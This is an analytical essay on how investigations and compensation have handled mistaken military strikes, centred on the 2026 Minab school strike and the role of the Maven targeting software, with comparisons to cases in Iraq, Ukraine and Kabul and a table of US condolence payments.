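On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but had not released its report by mid-October. Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from officials involved in the investigation, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg News. Their account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

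The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. The walls and entrances that separated the school from the base seem to have been complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

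As early as 2019, an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and logged a note about them in a system not connected to the military's main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility when the war began. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the outdated data to US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East.

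In the last days of February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and the plan was to hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Centcom planned the attack with Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines more than 150 kinds of data. Staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars. They entered the Minab site with its old classification, and it became a recommended target for the first day.

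Several people normally review a target after that, including imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the site's military classification remained high throughout these reviews. Even if the reviewers were diligent, they all had the same wrong information. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that they had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old satellite pictures with current ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

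Centcom also had specialists in preventing civilian harm, who map the civilians around a target and look for less dangerous ways to attack it. In recent years they had routinely reviewed targets, although no rule required it. Their team had shrunk from ten people to one, and planners had decided not to involve them, so no specialist reviewed the Minab site. Nobody knows whether they would have spotted the school, but they would have been looking for civilians, while the others who checked the target already believed it was military.

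### An error that was harmless for years

For about seven years after the analyst's note, the mistake did no harm, and anyone with access to the database could have corrected it by changing one entry. It was then no more serious than a wrong address in a benefits file. It became irreversible when the missiles hit. Many lethal errors probably begin as clerical errors that somebody could have fixed in a few minutes, although people commonly treat them as a separate kind of mistake that can't be corrected.

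Analysts also had time to check the target just before the attack, because the school was a fixed site. Laurie Blank, a special counsel at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, distinguishes planned targets from those that soldiers find during a fight. "A rush to hit pre-planned targets just isn't the same thing," she says in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, especially when a country has chosen to start the operation. If an analyst needed an hour to compare old and new pictures of each target, 25 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week. They could have done this long before anyone ordered an attack, because the Revolutionary Guard's bases had been on file for years, so the checks need not have delayed the attack or sacrificed the advantage of surprise.

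How far the software contributed is disputed. According to the officials, some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts agree that the government is mainly responsible for the data. If both accounts are right, the staff made an error of omission, because they relied on the software for a warning that its maker had never promised.

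Three sources gave CNN a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", although the platform for developing targets had built-in alerts. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in a different program from Maven, or reached different people. But the problems they describe need different fixes. A new warning would help staff who never received one, but it wouldn't stop a commander who had decided to ignore warnings.

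In March, officials quoted by The New York Times (2026) blamed human error and thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. They were right to reject the idea that a machine had decided by itself to bomb a school, but "human error" is a poor description of what later accounts report. In those accounts, the analyst noticed the change, but the mistake went uncorrected because nobody had connected two computer systems, staff misunderstood a third, and their superiors had left them too little time.

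After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. The change suggests that the Pentagon could have asked for such a check before the war, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective. It also shows that a system can be repaired within months of a fatal error, even while the government refuses to say what went wrong. The new features may still miss a note like the analyst's, unless Maven can read the system where the analyst left it.

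### A report that the Pentagon has not released

Outsiders have thoroughly documented the deaths from the airstrike on an Iranian school. Drop Site News reporters spoke to teachers, parents and firefighters and counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded, while UN and Iranian officials count at least 168 dead. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran doesn't have.

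The American government has been much slower to acknowledge what happened. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and Associated Press (2026) reports that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been struck. But President Trump at first blamed Iran. Zee News reports that on 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with American forces. In July Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

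The officials said that by September the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then told Pentagon staff they planned to hold the report back until after the November elections at the earliest. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The bill may achieve little, because the Pentagon decides when the 30 days begin and says the investigation is still going on. A deadline set for a fixed date would be harder for the Pentagon to evade.

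The military can explain deaths to families when it wants to. On 1 March, the day after the Minab strike, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. In mid-November, army officers briefed at least three of the soldiers' families on an investigation of nearly 400 pages, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. One relative said her briefing lasted about three hours. The army has not published the report, and several relatives were frustrated by what they considered a lack of accountability. But they could question a general about it, which nobody in Minab can do. Investigators could reach an American base more easily than an Iranian city, but that hardly explains the silence about Minab, because much of the evidence about that strike is in American files.

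In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike on the school was a war crime. It reached the same conclusion about another strike the same day, on Lamerd, where clouds of tungsten pellets killed 22 people. Hindustan Times identifies the crime as launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission said the United States had not done all it could to check whether the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

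The mission's 18-page report is not binding, and a court would need stronger proof than reasonable grounds to convict a commander. The Defense Department declined to comment. Anna Kelly, a White House spokeswoman, said the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. A senior official had told Bloomberg that the United States "does not target civilians". Neither statement addresses the mission's finding that the United States failed to check the target properly. Just Security notes that buildings on the same block are lawful targets because the Revolutionary Guard's navy uses them. The legal question is therefore what the Pentagon could have learned about one building among them, and the Pentagon's own report probably contains the best evidence on that.

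The report might also clarify the software's role. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth how the military had used AI in selecting the school, but the Pentagon would not answer publicly while the investigation continued. Anthropic's model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest, although officials said it doesn't create targets directly. According to Amnesty International USA, the company's chief executive admitted that he didn't know whether or how the military had used its software to select targets in Iran. A developer that doesn't know how its product was used can't look for the product's errors until the customer reports them.

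### Missing records in Iraq

In the Minab case the records exist, but the government is withholding them. One of the American strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024 killed the student Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. The military says it can't tell whether software helped pick the target, because it lacks the relevant records. Yet Schuyler Moore, the Centcom official who had disclosed the use of machine learning that night, told Bloomberg (2024) that "every step that involves AI has a human checking in at the end".

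Without those records, nobody can test Moore's assurance in this case. An investigator who can't tell whether software proposed a target can't find out who checked the proposal, or how carefully. Whether software proposed this target could matter a good deal, because al-Rawi died in western Iraq, and Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 percent in that kind of desert when the weather changes the landscape. But the missile hit a parked car a few metres from him, so the military may have picked the target it wanted and misjudged who was nearby.

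Militaries can still keep such records when they use machine learning. The agency that analyses satellite images for the Pentagon uses AI so routinely that it has created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. If the military kept that label in a target's file until after the strike, a clerk could check in minutes whether AI-generated intelligence had been used. In 2026, negotiators in Geneva dropped proposed traceability rules that might have encouraged armies to keep such labels on file.

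Even the official count of that night's victims is unclear. In a December 2024 report, the military admitted two civilian deaths but did not say whether they occurred in Iraq or Syria, according to another Airwars record. In a review published the following summer, the Pentagon admitted one civilian casualty. Families who had received no letter could not tell from these totals whether the military had counted their dead relatives.

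### A computer in the wreckage

Investigators in Ukraine learned a surprising amount about an attack by an autonomous weapon, even though no operator could explain why it attacked. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports the findings of Ukrainian experts and officers. People had programmed the drone to fly to the station. Once there, it was to choose its own exact target, probably the propane tanks, but it hit a wall on the way.

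Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence that nobody was steering the drone. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones carried cameras but no antennas. They also contained an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. The Russians had not encrypted it, so Ukrainian experts could view the terrain pictures that kept the drone on course and examine the code, which they said showed the kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise.

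This evidence comes from one side in a war. Officials showed reporters wreckage from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed only that photographs of that wreckage showed its computer. The code and training targets can't establish what the fatal drone detected in its last seconds or why it hit the wall. Investigators would need a recording from the flight to determine that, and Kramer mentions none.

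The findings are still enough to show that people made the most important decision, which was to send the drone to a civilian petrol station. Its collision with the wall was a machine's error. Ukrainian officers say Russia has been testing these drones against pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations. If that is true, better recognition software would have led the drone to the tanks, where an explosion could have killed more people.

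The investigators were also lucky. They had access to the site, some of the drones had failed to explode, and the computer was unprotected. Encryption or a more complete explosion would have kept them from recovering the code. An army investigating its own weapon would depend less on luck if it stored a copy of the software and the instructions before launch. The Ukrainians have published more than the Pentagon has about Minab, even though they had less information than such an army could have.

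### What earlier inquiries missed

Armies were failing to investigate mistaken strikes long before they used Maven. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, drone operators followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing a bomb attack. Their missile killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine of his relatives, including seven children. The Pentagon's most senior general called the strike "righteous". Twelve days after the strike, *The New York Times* used security camera footage and interviews with his colleagues to show that Ahmadi had been giving people lifts and loading containers of water. A week later the Pentagon admitted its mistake.

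An Air Force inspector general then concluded that the operators had interpreted what they saw to fit what they already believed, and had communicated badly with others who were watching. He found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. People found and explained the error within about ten weeks, but Ahmadi's relatives had the advantage that he died in a capital city full of cameras and foreign reporters.

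In December 2021 the same newspaper published the journalist Azmat Khan's study of more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. None contained a finding of wrongdoing or recorded any disciplinary action. Military investigators had visited the site in one case and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two. Khan and her colleagues visited about a hundred sites. The military calculated that it had mistaken civilians for fighters in 4 percent of the cases where it acknowledged causing civilian casualties, but the figure was 17 percent at the sites the journalists visited.

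Those sites weren't a random sample, so the true rate may be lower than 17 percent. But the military's method was very unlikely to produce a reliable figure. If analysts mistook a farmer for a fighter in aerial footage, investigators who later watched the same footage would probably make the same mistake. Their count would then leave out the errors that matter most in an audit of targeting.

Investigators do better when they have troops nearby. In 2020, researchers at Columbia Law School and the Center for Civilians in Conflict reviewed 228 American military investigations from 2002 to 2015, most of them from Afghanistan and Iraq, and found that investigators had visited the site in about 16 percent of cases. Visits can be dangerous, and an air force fighting over hostile territory often can't arrange them, but it can still telephone survivors or ask local organisations for information.

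One later inquiry was more thorough. In May 2023 an American strike in Syria killed Lutfi Hasan Masto, whom the military had mistaken for an Al Qaeda target. CENTCOM said investigators interviewed more than forty witnesses, asked non-governmental organisations for information and visited sites in the United States, Iraq and Jordan. Its summary lists no visit to Syria. The summary acknowledges that Masto was a civilian killed by mistake, but it withholds many of the facts as classified and does not explain why the military misidentified him. It concludes that the strike complied with the law and with Pentagon policy.

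### Fewer people to look for mistakes

The Kabul strike led the Biden administration to strengthen the Pentagon's protection of civilians. In 2022 the administration launched a programme that called for mapping civilians in real time and analysing the risks to them before an attack. The programme grew to about 200 people, roughly 30 of them at a new centre for civilian protection, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. They also worked on responding to harm after a strike.

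*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Hegseth cut the teams by about 90 percent, leaving fewer than 20 people across the Pentagon. Centcom restored a handful of positions during the war with Iran. The administration also lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and fired inspectors general. These officials investigate their own departments, and one had explained the Kabul strike.

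Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. That is plausible, though some of them had worked on it and the claim can't be tested. The programme existed when American strikes killed Masto and al-Rawi, so it didn't prevent every mistake. Al-Rawi's family waited almost a year for a letter, but the military did admit both deaths.

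Centcom says it still takes civilian harm seriously. Cooper has told Congress that the command is focusing on reducing it, and in October 2026 the command held a symposium on the subject with technical experts and foreign allies. Centcom could do more to prevent another strike on a school by requiring a civilian-harm review of every planned target. One specialist couldn't review 1,000 targets in a few days, so it would also have to rehire staff.

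### Condolence payments and the right to reparation

An army that makes a condolence payment, which lawyers call *ex gratia*, chooses whether to pay and how much, and admits no fault. A state owes reparation, by contrast, when it has broken the law. International law has made states liable for violations of the laws of war since at least the Hague Convention of 1907, but the claim usually belongs to the victim's government. American law prevents relatives from suing the United States for damages over combat operations abroad, so even if the UN mission is right about Minab, the families can't use its findings to win compensation in an American court.

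A strike can also kill an innocent person without breaking the law, if the attacker made a reasonable mistake after taking feasible precautions. On Centcom's account, this is how Masto died, so his family would have no right to reparation even if they could sue. By contrast, Michigan's benefit agency refunded people it had wrongly accused without first asking whether its staff had been careful. A state could likewise promise to compensate the family of any civilian it kills by mistake, whether or not anyone was at fault. Commanders might then have less reason to deny a mistake, since admitting it would not mean admitting a crime.

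Without such a promise, payments have varied a great deal.

| Harm | American condolence payments |
|---|---|
| Deaths, injuries and damage in Iraq and Afghanistan, 2003–2006 | About $31 million in total, with a usual limit of $2,500 for a death in Iraq |
| Attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, 2015 | $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured |
| Air war in Iraq and Syria, 2014–2018 | Fewer than a dozen payments |
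| All operations in 2020 | None |
| Death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, 2024 | None, according to his brother |
| School in Minab, 2026 | None announced by October 2026 |

The total for 2003 to 2006 comes from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, and the count for the air war comes from Khan's study. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon offered Ahmadi's relatives condolence payments and help with moving to the United States. The Iraqi Red Crescent offered Al-Rawi's family 250,000 dinars (£141) to repair their house. The military declined to comment when asked about a payment from the United States.

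Congress authorised up to $3 million for condolence payments in 2020 and the Pentagon spent none of it, so a shortage of money doesn't explain these differences. At the Kunduz rate, payments for 157 deaths in Minab would come to $942,000, less than a third of that sum. The rules are a more serious obstacle. The law authorising the money required a commander to find that the recipient was friendly to the United States, which could exclude most families in a country that the United States is bombing.

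Payments are much larger when somebody can sue. Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 for an arrest that kept him in custody for about thirty hours, fifty times what the military paid for a death in Kunduz. Williams could take the city to court, whereas the relatives in Kunduz depended on what the military chose to pay.

However, a legal right helps victims little if nobody can enforce it. The families of those killed in Zaporizhzhia can file claims with the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023. The register records losses but doesn't pay compensation, and Russia has shown no willingness to pay.

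Iranian families have received substantial compensation from the United States before. In 1996 it agreed, without admitting legal liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians who died when the USS *Vincennes* shot down their airliner, an average of about $249,000 per victim. The settlement came more than seven years after the attack and ended a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice.
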